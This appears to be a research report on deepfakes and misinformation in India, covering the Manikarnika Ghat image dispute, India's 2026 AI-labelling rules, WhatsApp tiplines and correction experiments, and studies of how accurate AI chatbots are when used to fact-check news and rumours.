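Some people doubt a real clip even when nobody has called it fake. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, participants judged about 14% of the real presidential speeches to be fake.

Poor picture quality probably makes this worse. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 333 Americans a two-minute educational video about viruses. Some saw it with a filter that laid a shifting, half-transparent copy over the picture. They found the video less credible than those who saw it without the filter, even though the words were identical, and a second experiment repeated the result. Compression on WhatsApp looks different from this filter, but the finding suggests that a genuine video may be easier to dismiss after it has been forwarded many times.

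General advice about fakes can add to the doubt, as Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning did. Some earlier tips on spotting AI-made pictures, reviewed by Geissler and colleagues, helped people recognise fakes but made them worse at recognising real photographs.

Their own experiment, with 1,200 Americans, suggests that this side effect is avoidable. Participants received one of five short lessons, or none, then judged 15 images. The lessons were a written list of common flaws, the same list with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback after each attempt, and an explanation of how image generators work. They improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points while trust in real ones held up. Unlike a warning that fakes exist, which gives people a reason to doubt everything, these lessons taught them how to tell fake images from real ones. But lessons about visible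 flaws will help less as generators stop producing them.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, avoided that problem by teaching participants about persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, while reminding them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Among 749 Americans rating 20 written claims, average belief in the true ones was about 5.1 out of 7 with or without this briefing. The average improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones was too small to distinguish from chance, although the briefing helped with claims they found unfamiliar. The experiment did not test video.

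The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline offers short videos on recognising synthetic media in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Any test of whether these videos work should include genuine clips as well as fake ones.

### The shrine at Manikarnika Ghat

Genuine and false images were mixed together in a dispute in Varanasi in January 2026. The authorities were redeveloping Manikarnika Ghat, one of Hinduism's most sacred cremation grounds. Protesters alleged that demolition work there on 9 January had damaged an idol of Ahilyabai Holkar, an 18th-century queen. The district administration denied this, Scroll reported. Opposition politicians, including the AAP member of parliament Sanjay Singh, shared a collage of five pictures as evidence that the authorities were destroying temples.

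Uttar Pradesh's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath of the BJP, called the images "absurd and fake" and accused Congress of using AI-generated videos. On 17 January, police registered eight first information reports, which open criminal investigations in India. According to Madhyamam, the complaint alleged that an X user had shared AI-generated and misleading images the day before.

The allegations went beyond AI. News On AIR's *FIRs against 8 over misleading social media content on Varanasi's Manikarnika Ghat* (2026) lists misleading Hindus with images of deities, disturbing social harmony, and tarnishing the reputation of the government and the agency doing the work, which had filed the complaints. The Quint's *FIR Against Sanjay Singh, Pappu Yadav for 'Misleading' Manikarnika Ghat Content*, a digest of press reports, quotes a senior police officer as saying that people who reposted or commented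 on the posts would also face action.

BOOM investigated each picture in the collage. Bhardwaj (2026) reported in *Viral Manikarnika Images Mixed Fact And Fiction, But A Shrine Was Demolished* that three were misleading and two were authentic.

| Picture in the collage | What BOOM found | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broken Shivlings, emblems of the god Shiva | Taken elsewhere in Varanasi in 2018 | Newspaper report found by image search |
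| Tree fallen on a structure | An accident in 2021 at a nearby temple project | News report from that year |
| Damaged temple | The temple was intact | A reporter's visit |
| Hydraulic hammer breaking masonry | Genuine footage of the demolition | Instagram video from 12 January, confirmed by a local activist |
| Disfigured head of an idol | Genuine footage of the rubble | Video from 11 January, whose maker stood by it |

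BOOM supported the two genuine pictures with other evidence of the shrine's destruction. It located the shrine using archived Google Street View pictures and old YouTube videos, and its reporter found sand and soil where the shrine had stood. Someone had also broadcast the demolition live on 9 January. A trust run by the queen's family released an earlier photograph of the building and confirmed its destruction. None of this evidence required a detection program. Checkers will often have to prove that a clip is real in this way, because a program that finds no sign of AI may have missed one.

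Officials had good grounds for calling the collage misleading. The police commissioner also described the damaged-temple picture as AI-generated. The temple was undamaged, but that does not show how the picture was made. The district magistrate said that no temple had been damaged, which might be defensible if he did not count the shrine as one. But dismissing the whole collage as fake also dismissed two real records of a demolition. The three misleading pictures made those records easier to dismiss, as happens when people add old photographs to genuine footage to make it more dramatic.

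BOOM published its findings on 29 January, 12 days after the police opened their cases. Nobody seems to have measured whether the officials' statements made residents disbelieve the demolition, so the case shows an attempt to discredit genuine images but not how well it worked. The criminal cases may also have discouraged people from sharing real footage or sending it to a checker.

### What India's labelling rules require

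India's IT ministry (MeitY) proposed labelling rules for synthetic content in October 2025. Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* reported that internet companies told the ministry the draft was vague and technologically unviable. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the proposal was too broad and focused too much on platforms. It wanted the definition to centre on intent to deceive and exclude harmless uses of AI.

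The ministry published the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio and visual material created or altered by computer that shows a person or event convincingly enough to seem real. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an Indian law firm's analysis, explains that the rules exclude pure text, routine edits and good-faith uses such as subtitles. The definition does not require AI, so a deceptively spliced recording of a speech could qualify. An old flood photograph with a false caption probably would not, because the picture itself is unaltered.

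The rules require platforms to take reasonable technical measures to stop users making or sharing prohibited synthetic content, which includes sexual images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive impersonations. Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata identifying the service that made it. Platforms may not help users remove the label or the metadata. The ministry dropped a proposal to make labels fill at least 10% of the picture.

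In India, platforms with more than five million registered users must also ask users to declare whether content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic content, all before publication. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), platforms must obey government or court removal orders within three hours, down from 36. A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post.

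The government said it would give companies time to build labelling systems before applying the rules strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026). In April the ministry proposed a label visible for the whole length of a clip, according to Vision IAS's *Constant AI Labelling, Lasting Pain* (2026). In August an official said the ministry might separately introduce a rule making its advisories and codes of practice binding on platforms, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported. The government has also introduced the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026).

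### What the rules can do inside encrypted chats

It is unclear how far the labelling duties apply to private messages. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the final rules cover services that merely transmit or share synthetic content, which could include messaging platforms. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that an older part of the same rules already treats WhatsApp as one of the large platforms. But MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), an official FAQ, says the duty to obtain a declaration applies before users "display, upload or publish" information. Posting to a WhatsApp Channel is plainly publishing, but sending a clip privately to a relative may not be.

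Even if the duties apply, WhatsApp cannot inspect the clip on its servers. The app could ask senders to declare AI content, but a forger would lie. Software on the phone could look for an AI marker before encrypting the file, without telling the company anything. This check would catch a clip only if the service that made it added a marker and the marker survived earlier copying.

The most useful protection is therefore a label people can see or hear, built into the picture or sound itself by the service that generates it, although a forger can choose a tool that doesn't add one. Honest users will label more of their content than dishonest ones, so the labels should work better against AI slop that people forward without thinking than against a deliberately faked confession.

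Removal orders can take down a Channel post but not the copies in private groups. On open platforms, the three-hour deadline could help contain a fake just before polling day. It could also lead a platform to remove genuine footage, because three hours leaves little time to question an official's claim that a video is AI-made. BOOM, for comparison, published its account of Manikarnika Ghat nearly two weeks after the police acted. As a safeguard, the ministry requires orders to come from a court or from a senior officer who gives reasons, but this will protect real recordings only if officers check the claim before they sign.

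### Evidence that would show what helps

A simple audit could test whether labelling works. Researchers could upload several hundred AI-made clips and as many genuine ones to each large platform, in several Indian languages, and count how many of each received a label. They could then forward the labelled clips through a chain of phones on WhatsApp and record how many labels and metadata tags survived each step. Repeating the audit every few months would show whether strict enforcement made any difference. Surveys that test the labels' effect on belief should include real footage with false captions, since such footage would carry no label.

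The Deepfakes Analysis Unit could help show how well detection programs work in India by publishing the language, length, program scores and specialists' final verdict for each clip it resolves. It would need to include clips found to be genuine so that others could work out how often the programs raise false alarms.

The effect of faster verification is harder to test because checkers hurry with the clips that spread fastest, so quick checks look as if they made no difference. When a tipline receives more equally urgent clips than its staff can handle, it could choose at random which to check first. Researchers could then use donated WhatsApp messages to compare how long clips checked earlier and later kept circulating, and how many groups received a verdict while people were still sharing the clip.

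Testing the liar's dividend would take an experiment with a genuine Hindi recording of a politician who has agreed to take part. One group would see only the recording, a second would also hear the politician dismiss it as AI, and a third would hear the dismissal and then read a fact-check showing that the recording was real. Researchers would ask whether participants believed the recording and what they thought of the politician. In Hameleers and Marquart's pilot, the deepfake accusation lowered credibility by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, if ratings varied as much as in the main study. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the experiment would need about 360 people in each group to detect a fact-check that restored half of that loss. The politician would still have benefited from lying if the fact-check restored belief in the recording but the politician's ratings stayed as high as they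 were after the denial.

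## Whether corrections can reach people inside private chats

Even after fact-checkers prove that a clip is fake, the correction reaches someone in an encrypted chat only if they ask a tipline, subscribe to a fact-checker's messages, or hear it from another member. A tipline replies only to the person who asked, while a reply posted in a group goes to every member.

Studies of tiplines mostly measure reach and speed, while the experiments with subscribers and chat members measure belief and, in some cases, behaviour or willingness to share.

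### How a tipline matches a message to a fact-check

When a user forwards a message, the tipline's software first looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim. For text, a language model converts the message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares this list with those of earlier messages, usually by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when two arrows point in exactly the same direction. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, counted two messages as the same claim when their similarity was at least 0.9.

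For images, the software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of 256 ones and zeros, which changes only slightly when someone crops the picture or saves it in another format. Kazemi and colleagues treated two images as the same if fewer than 31 digits differed.

If a fact-check of the claim already exists, the tipline sends it at once. Otherwise, a person decides whether the message contains a claim that evidence can settle. If a fact-check follows, the tipline sends it to the users who asked.

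The software sometimes sends the user a fact-check of something else, or misses a true match. In an earlier test, the text model that Kazemi and colleagues used scored 0.73 on a measure that combines both kinds of error and equals 1 when there are none. Its average for English and Hindi was 0.85. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.73 would mean that 27% of the matches were wrong and that the software missed 27% of the true ones.

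### The tipline in the 2019 general election

The Indian organisation PROTO ran a WhatsApp tipline during the 2019 election, with technical help from WhatsApp. PROTO advertised the number in the press and on Facebook, and received 157,995 messages in four months. After removing exact duplicates, Kazemi and colleagues had 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

Over 40% of the images were pictures of newspapers or other images containing text, and about 35% were memes. The three most popular images were all false, and at least 60 people sent in each one. One was an old government circular that people presented as a leaked warning of a terrorist plot during the election.

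A journalist then reviewed the 559 text claims that had arrived in at least five wordings, and judged that 257 could be fact-checked. Many of the others were advertising or questions about the tipline. The most common election claim was that people missing from the voter list should demand a "challenge vote", and that there would be a fresh poll wherever more than 14% of votes were "tender votes", a related kind. Users submitted versions of it 2,121 times in five languages.

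Kazemi and colleagues compared the tipline with more than 5,000 public political groups to see how well it reflected what was circulating. Of the items shared over 100 times in those groups, 67% of the images and 23% of the texts had also reached the tipline. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of the 119 most popular texts (10%), partly because there were far fewer fact-checks than tips. A tip also shows only that someone was curious or suspicious. Still, the difference suggests that fact-checkers who watch only public platforms miss much of what WhatsApp users see. Three-quarters of the distinct images on the tipline never appeared in the public groups, and some of them probably came from private chats.

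About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images in the public groups reached the tipline before they appeared in the groups. But across all images that appeared in both places, only 38.9% of the shares in the groups came after the first tip. For texts, the figure was 32%. So even if the tipline had answered instantly and its users had passed on every answer, most shares in the groups would already have happened.

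Kazemi and colleagues had no record of the replies, so they could not calculate how many users got an answer. PROTO had promised to check only some of what it received, and many users wrote again to ask what had happened to their requests. The government's fact-check unit published about one check for every 26 queries within its remit.

### How long users waited in 2021

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) includes data on the answers tiplines gave. Six Indian fact-checkers in the Ekta consortium each ran a tipline while four states and one union territory voted, during the second wave of Covid-19. The study covers 580 text messages that fact-checkers had rated, sent by 451 users in English, Hindi and Telugu.

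Fact-checkers gave a verdict on only 196 of the 580, rating 105 false, 33 partly false and 58 true. They marked the other 384, about two-thirds, as inconclusive, out of scope or needing more information. Some of these were not claims, such as a question about the capital of India. Others were plausible local rumours, including one that 276 newspaper distributors in Jaipur had tested positive for Covid-19.

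Fact-checks took two to three days on average, and fact-checkers finished 94% of them within four days. The reported overall average was 2.92 days, but the averages for each language (2.15 days for English, 2.98 for Hindi and 3.2 for Telugu) would give a figure nearer 2.6. On the 2019 tipline, half the submissions of a typical claim arrived within five hours, and 90% within about five days. Most people who ask about a new rumour will therefore have to wait, and they may have forgotten the message or forwarded it by the time they get an answer. AI chatbots could help by answering sooner, if their answers were accurate enough.

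The sample excludes messages that nobody checked, so it does not show how often users were ignored. It also excludes images, audio and video, which made up more than 60% of the tips. A suspected deepfake would arrive in one of those formats, and may take longer to check because of the forensic work.

No one in the sample had sent checked claims to more than one organisation. Shahi and Hale conclude that each fact-checker has its own audience, so a user may wait days for an answer that another tipline already has. Hale, who worked on both tipline studies, is research director of Meedan, a non-profit that makes tipline software, and so has an interest in tiplines succeeding.

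### Messages to subscribers in Zimbabwe

People who subscribe to a WhatsApp service can receive corrections without having to ask for them. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) tested this approach during Zimbabwe's first Covid-19 lockdown with Kubatana, a civil society organisation that had about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Kubatana reached them through 133 broadcast lists, each of which can deliver a message privately to up to 256 people.

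In each of two weeks, the researchers sent a message on Monday to about half of the lists, chosen at random, and on Saturday to the rest. Kubatana surveyed everyone on Thursday, before the Saturday group had seen the message. The first week's message explained how the virus spread and why people should keep their distance. The second week's message debunked fake cures.

Subscribers who had received the message scored 0.26 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points, higher on factual questions. The researchers expected some people to lie if asked directly whether they were breaking the lockdown, so they used a list experiment. Some respondents saw four harmless activities and reported only how many they had done in the past three days. Others saw the same four plus visiting friends or family. If the first group averaged 2.0 activities and the second 2.4, about 40% of the second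 group must have made a visit, without anyone having to admit to one individually.

By this method, 37% of those still waiting for the message had visited someone, compared with 7% of those who had received it. That 30-point drop is very large for one WhatsApp message, and the estimate is imprecise because it relies on averages from four fairly small groups. If the number of activities typically varied by about one from person to person, the true drop could be anywhere from 3 to 57 percentage points.

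Only 864 people answered, 2% of subscribers in the first week and 1% in the second. Bowles and colleagues point out that these subscribers had chosen to hear from a human rights organisation and were probably receptive to it. Extra messages may also drive some subscribers away. Kubatana sent three times as many messages as usual during the study, and four people unsubscribed, a small number but unusual for the organisation. The trial is good evidence that a trusted sender can inform its own subscribers within days. It could not show whether the knowledge lasted, because everyone had received the message by Saturday, which left no comparison group.

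### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

A longer trial in South Africa tested whether repeated fact-checks teach people to judge claims that no one has checked for them. The researchers enrolled 8,947 adults through Facebook advertisements between October 2020 and September 2021. Every two weeks for six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent the treatment groups three fact-checks on WhatsApp, mostly about politics and health. A control group received none.

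The fact-checks came in four formats. One was a text message with a single sentence on each claim and a link to the full article. The other three were podcasts: one of six to eight minutes, a shorter one, and a long one whose presenters sympathised with people who had been fooled because they were worried about their families. The researchers paid most of the treatment group a little more if they did well in monthly quizzes on the fact-checks. The rest took quizzes on popular culture, so they had no financial reason to read or listen to the fact-checks.

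The payments greatly increased take-up. Participants given the fact-check quizzes correctly answered about 50% of questions on recent fact-checks, compared with 40% in the control group. The share who signed up to keep receiving the podcast rose from 75% to 89%. People without the incentive engaged much less and improved little at judging news. Readers opened only about 11% of the links in the text messages, but the messages themselves included the verdict.

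Even with the incentive, the effects on belief were small. At the end of the study, participants rated two true and two false stories that Africa Check had not covered. The treatment groups were better at telling them apart by 0.06 standard deviations, which puts their average participant ahead of about 52% of the control group. They were also more sceptical of well-known conspiracy theories, by 0.11 standard deviations. The improvement came mostly from greater doubt about false stories, and trust in true ones did not clearly change.

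The short texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, and only the sympathetic podcast matched them on discernment. People who received the texts or the sympathetic podcast also reported sharing slightly less of what they saw on social media. Those who received the texts reported taking more precautions against Covid-19. No format changed where people got their news or how often they checked it.

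These results come from people who had joined a study, and only 4,543 of them completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not distort the comparison, but those who stayed were unusually engaged. A fact-checker with an ordinary subscription list in India would probably see something closer to the result without payments. In a trial registration, Bowles et al. (2022) describe a follow-up that would measure the effects about nine months after the messages stopped.

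Both trials measured only subscribers, so they provide no evidence about the other members of a subscriber's family group, who get the fact-check only if the subscriber posts it there.

### Corrections from another member of the chat

Two experiments on corrections by ordinary users in India seem to have conflicting results. In an online experiment with about 5,100 people, *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) found that these corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, including claims tied to people's group identities. Partisanship did not consistently weaken the effect. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) found reductions that were small and often indistinguishable from chance. Badrinathan co-wrote both papers.

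| | Badrinathan and Chauchard | Altay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2019 | March 2021 |
| Participants | About 5,100 Hindi speakers, recruited on Facebook | 1,000 people each in India, Brazil and the UK, from survey panels |
| False claims | Politics, health, sport and other subjects | Covid-19 |
| What they saw | Screenshots of invented WhatsApp chats | Real Facebook posts, in English in India |
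| Correction | A reply in the chat, from bare doubt to a cited fact-check | A short comment, with or without a link to a fact-check |
| Comparison group | A reply that did not challenge the claim | No comment |

In the earlier experiment, one user posted a rumour and another replied. According to BOOM, some replies expressed only disbelief, while others cited a source such as Alt News, Vishvas News or the *Times of India*. Citing a source improved the correction in only a minority of cases, and only slightly.

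In the later experiment, each participant saw three true posts and six false ones, and the correction groups saw corrections to four of the false posts. In India, a correction with a link lowered belief by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to about one person in six moving down one point. A correction without a link lowered it by 0.08, which could be due to chance. Willingness to share fell by 0.17 with a link and 0.07 without one. The reductions were between 0.07 and 0.11 points in Brazil and no more than 0.07 in Britain.

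Both experiments found that corrections helped in India, and neither found that including a source reliably made them more effective. In the combined data from the three countries, the difference between corrections with and without a link was not statistically significant.

The choice of comparison may explain part of the remaining gap. In the 2019 experiment, the second user replied "thank you" to the uncorrected rumour. Unlike a post with no comment, that reply could have made the rumour look accepted and raised belief in it, which would make the corrections look more effective.

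Participants in 2019 also held more false beliefs that a correction could reduce. In ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*, Badrinathan and Chauchard reported that more than three-quarters of an online sample of over 5,000 people believed that drinking cow urine strengthens the immune system. In 2021 the average Indian participant rated the false Covid-19 posts at about 1.5 out of 3, halfway between "not very accurate" and "somewhat accurate". The British average was below 1, which left little false belief to correct.

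The participants and timing also differed. The Indian participants in 2021 read English posts and were fairly well educated, and a year of public health messages may already have settled their views. With about 330 people in each group, the later experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in any one country. Altay and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to the effect of a single short correction, since their participants saw corrected posts mixed with others, as people do in a busy feed. But the Hindi experiment is closer to an Indian group chat in language, format and subject.

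As in the test of corrections backed by scripture, participants in both experiments watched strangers correct each other. Neither experiment tested what happens when the person who posted the rumour argues back.

If "I don't think that's true" works without evidence, as the 2019 result suggests, it may also work against true stories. Badrinathan and Chauchard warn in ThePrint that political actors have reasons to "correct" accurate information. Altay and colleagues found that correcting some posts did not make people doubt the true ones, but nobody in their experiment challenged a true post. If someone shares a genuine recording of a politician in a chat, a supporter's casual "that's AI" might make others doubt it.

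### Whether people correct their relatives

Peer corrections were rare in the Jharkhand village groups that Garimella and colleagues studied, where a member corrected the falsehood in only one of 158 cases. One of the researchers behind the Bihar school lessons told Rediff that children learn to defer to elders, and so do not question what a parent or uncle forwards.

Young people do sometimes correct their elders, but rarely in the way the experiments did. Malhotra and Pearce (*Facing Falsehoods*, 2022) interviewed 26 people in Delhi aged 18 to 26 about the false messages that older relatives shared on WhatsApp. The interviewees worried about *izzat*, the honour and reputation that a person shares with their whole family. One man feared that distant relatives would blame his parents for bringing him up badly. A woman asked her cousin to correct an aunt and uncle, because she expected them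 to complain to her parents if she did it herself.

Many interviewees were blunt with their own parents and more careful with everyone else. Some explained in general terms that forwards are often unreliable, without mentioning the specific message. Others brought up the broader subject later, in person. This was common when the falsehood concerned religion or a minority, where they thought facts alone would achieve little.

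Sending a link was another way to be polite. A lawyer told Malhotra and Pearce that a link let her show relatives they were wrong without having to say so. Even if a link does not make a correction more persuasive, it may make people more willing to send one, which the experiments could not detect. Similarly, Shahi and Hale cite a 2022 study in which WhatsApp users passed on debunks at high rates when the debunks came from someone close to them.

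Indirect and private corrections have drawbacks, however. If a son tells his father over dinner that a video is fake, the other members of the family group who watched it never hear the correction. General advice about forwards may not make clear which message was false.

The interviewees were mostly students and young professionals, whom the researchers found through personal contacts. Malhotra and Pearce analysed only the occasions on which people corrected someone, so the study shows how people correct others but not how often. A survey asking people what they did about the last false message they noticed would give a rough rate, although people might overreport making corrections.

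### Debunked images that kept circulating

People often share false images after fact-checkers have debunked them. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?*, matched images that fact-checkers had rated false with images shared in public political WhatsApp groups around the 2019 Indian election and the 2018 Brazilian one. They found 205 such images in over 4,200 Indian groups and 135 in over 400 Brazilian groups. In India, 82.2% of the shares came after the first fact-check, compared with 40.7% in Brazil.

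One image with more than 1,000 shares inflates the Indian figure, which falls to 71.7% without it. Even then, most of the sharing happened when anyone who checked could have learned that the images were false.

This result shows that publishing a verdict on a website leaves most of the problem unsolved. It does not show that the fact-checks had no effect, since nobody knows how often people would have shared the images without them. The percentage also rises when fact-checkers work quickly, because more of the sharing then happens after the check, and when an old hoax returns at every election.

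### Matching images on the phone

Reis and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp use these existing verdicts without reading anyone's messages. The app would keep a regularly updated list of hashes of debunked images on each phone. When a user tried to send an image, the app would check its hash against the list before encrypting the message. If it found a match, it could warn the user or stop them from sending the image. The recipient's phone would run the same check after decrypting the message, and could label the image and prevent further forwarding.

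Tiplines could supply the list of known misinformation that phones check messages against. Kazemi and colleagues estimate that on-device matching of text and images could catch up to 40% of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups if fact-checkers chose the right items and worked quickly. Like Shahi and Hale, they compare the idea to antivirus software, which people choose to install from a supplier they trust. Letting people choose would avoid giving one company or government control of the list, but the people most likely to install such software are probably those who already check what they read.

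The most common kind of false content in India, real pictures with false captions, is hard to handle with hashes because a hash identifies only the picture. It cannot distinguish a 2018 flood photograph with the wrong date from the same photograph with the right one. Blocking the photograph would be wrong because it would also block accurate messages. A label giving the place and date would be accurate in both cases, and more useful than the word "false".

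Hash matching can catch copies of a known image, including cropped ones, but someone with an image generator can make fifty new pictures of the same invented event, each with its own hash. Fact-checkers would have to find and list every one. Matching should work better on a deepfake that spreads as a single file, such as a fake confession, though video and audio need their own kinds of hash.

Reis and colleagues acknowledge that adding software to the phone could create security weaknesses. They also suggest that WhatsApp's owner could choose to count matches with debunked images and identify people who repeatedly send them. Reporting matches would tell the company something about the content of private messages, which encryption is meant to prevent. Keeping every match on the phone would protect privacy better, but outsiders could not tell how well the system worked.

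### Testing the routes with AI-made clips

None of these studies was designed to test corrections of synthetic media, and nearly all of the fieldwork took place between 2019 and 2021, before voice cloning became cheap. The results may still apply in part. An unsourced "that's fake" in a chat resembles the one-sentence warnings that roughly halved a deepfake's influence in experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues. But in those experiments the researchers gave the warnings, and they did so before showing the video. Chat members can also seldom explain how they know that a voice is synthetic, so a fact-check may add more to a correction of a cloned voice than it did to a correction of a written rumour.

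A trial in India could test this in existing groups, using false items already in circulation so that researchers would not have to spread any. The researchers would recruit one volunteer in each group and randomly assign the groups to three conditions. In the first, the volunteer would receive nothing until the end of the study. In the second, a fact-checker would send the volunteer short verdicts on WhatsApp every week. In the third, the volunteer would receive the same verdicts with a request to post them in the group. About half of the verdicts would concern AI-made audio and video, and the rest old or miscaptioned footage.

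After two months, the researchers would ask ten members of each group which items they had seen, whether they had seen a correction, and what they believed. Comparing the second and third conditions would show how much the results depend on someone speaking up. Many volunteers would probably stay silent even when asked. The researchers should report how many did, because that rate matters as much as the effect on belief.

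Ten members of one group provide less information than ten strangers, because their beliefs tend to be alike. If 5% of the variation in belief lay between groups, the trial would need 1.45 times (1 + 9 × 0.05) as many people as one that assigned individuals. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 2,320 people, or 232 groups, in each condition, and roughly 700 groups in all. That is feasible, since the Uttar Pradesh project collected messages from 5,953 groups. But most members of the trial's groups will not have agreed to take part, so the researchers should record only whether the chosen items and verdicts appear.

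## Whether AI chatbots can supply fact-checks at scale

Indian tiplines receive far more messages than their staff can check, and people who ask about a new rumour often wait days for a verdict. AI could help in three ways. A bot can find an existing human fact-check and send it to whoever asks. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Grok, can assess the claim itself. Other AI tools help human checkers find and investigate claims.

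Most of the evidence is about how accurate chatbots' answers are and how those answers change people's beliefs. Some studies also measure what people say they would share, but none measures how many members of a private chat an answer reaches.

### What each use could add

A bot that returns existing fact-checks can answer only what someone has already checked. In the Jharkhand village, even perfect matching would have left 98 of the 158 false viral items without an answer. The Hyderabad fact-checker Factly has been building such a bot, Tagore AI, which answers only from Factly's own verified work. Gupta reports in *From Norway to India* that Shashank Chouhan, an editor on the BBC's Indian-language services, told a publishers' conference that this approach leaves very little chance of invented answers. But such a bot could still pick the wrong fact-check or summarise the right one badly.

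A general chatbot could also try to answer the other 98, immediately and cheaply. In an American experiment that gave people a chatbot with live web search, the searches cost about 48 cents per participant, or six cents for each of the eight headlines they checked. At that rate, searches for all 157,995 messages sent to the 2019 election tipline would have cost about $9,500.

Tools for fact-checkers mostly save staff time. Gupta describes a system at Full Fact that monitors live television, news sites and social media, picks out claims that can be checked, and compares them with earlier fact-checks and official statistics. A Norwegian fact-checking cooperative worked with university researchers on a program that recognises tanks and artillery in war footage. These tools monitor public sources, so they cannot find a rumour that stays inside a family group chat. Software might help Indian tiplines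 more by sorting what users send. The government's fact-checking unit classed 72% of its queries as outside its remit, and a program could pass those to an organisation that covers them.

Human fact-checks also improve chatbots' judgements. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly alone and better when researchers gave them selected evidence.

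### Accuracy on news, and the gap in Hindi

The best recent evidence on Hindi comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions between 9 and 22 February 2026. The questions asked for precise details from same-day reporting by six BBC services, including Hindi. One Hindi question asked when and where on Kanpur's VIP Road a Lamborghini had crashed.

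Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. All six did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

The chatbots could interpret Hindi well enough, but they often retrieved the wrong sources. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details. Across all languages, over 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no useful one. When chatbots found the right article, they nearly always answered correctly.

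Chatbots would probably be less accurate on WhatsApp rumours than these scores suggest. In a test on a later day without the answer options, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. BBC articles are also easy to find online, whereas a rumour about one district of Bihar may have no reliable coverage in any language. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would face the same shortage of sources.

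Suzgun and colleagues also rewrote some questions to assume something false. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. This is especially relevant to tiplines, because someone who has just read a rumour may ask why the police are hiding a kidnapping rather than whether one took place.

Many people on X already use chatbots as fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. The study did not cover requests in Hindi or any other Indian language.

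### The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

When India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025, large numbers of users asked Grok and Perplexity to verify posts and videos. The chatbots often gave confident but wrong answers, according to Dheeshma of the Indian fact-checker NewsMeter in *When AI gets it wrong* (2025).

Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025). It also said footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to the Indian strikes. Both were ordinary miscaptioned videos, the kind Indian fact-checkers see most often.

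Another error could have endangered someone. Chowdhury (2025) reports in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* that a user on X asked Grok to name a woman in a photograph with two Bollywood figures. She was the journalist Rana Ayyub, but Grok named a YouTuber whom police had arrested on accusations of spying for Pakistan, and added that the images appeared to be genuine. False accusations have led to mob killings in India, so a wrong name from a chatbot can do more harm than no answer.

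Reporters collected these cases because the answers were wrong, so the cases do not show how often Grok erred. But they fit Suzgun and colleagues' finding about sources, since little reliable reporting exists in the first hours of a conflict. The following month, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described similar problems in another war.

### Synthetic images and false captions

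General chatbots have also wrongly identified fake pictures and videos as real. Gemini told AFP's fact-checkers that an AI-made picture of a woman was authentic and invented details about her identity, according to eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*. Grok called a fake video of a giant anaconda genuine and cited scientific expeditions in support.

Those examples date from 2025, but Full Fact found similar errors in 2026. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article. The chatbots' errors included describing AI-generated political banners as real, a fake council poster as official, and unrelated footage as coming from Iran or Israel. The chatbots could not yet find Full Fact's verdict, which made the test realistic for someone who asks about a clip on the day it appears.

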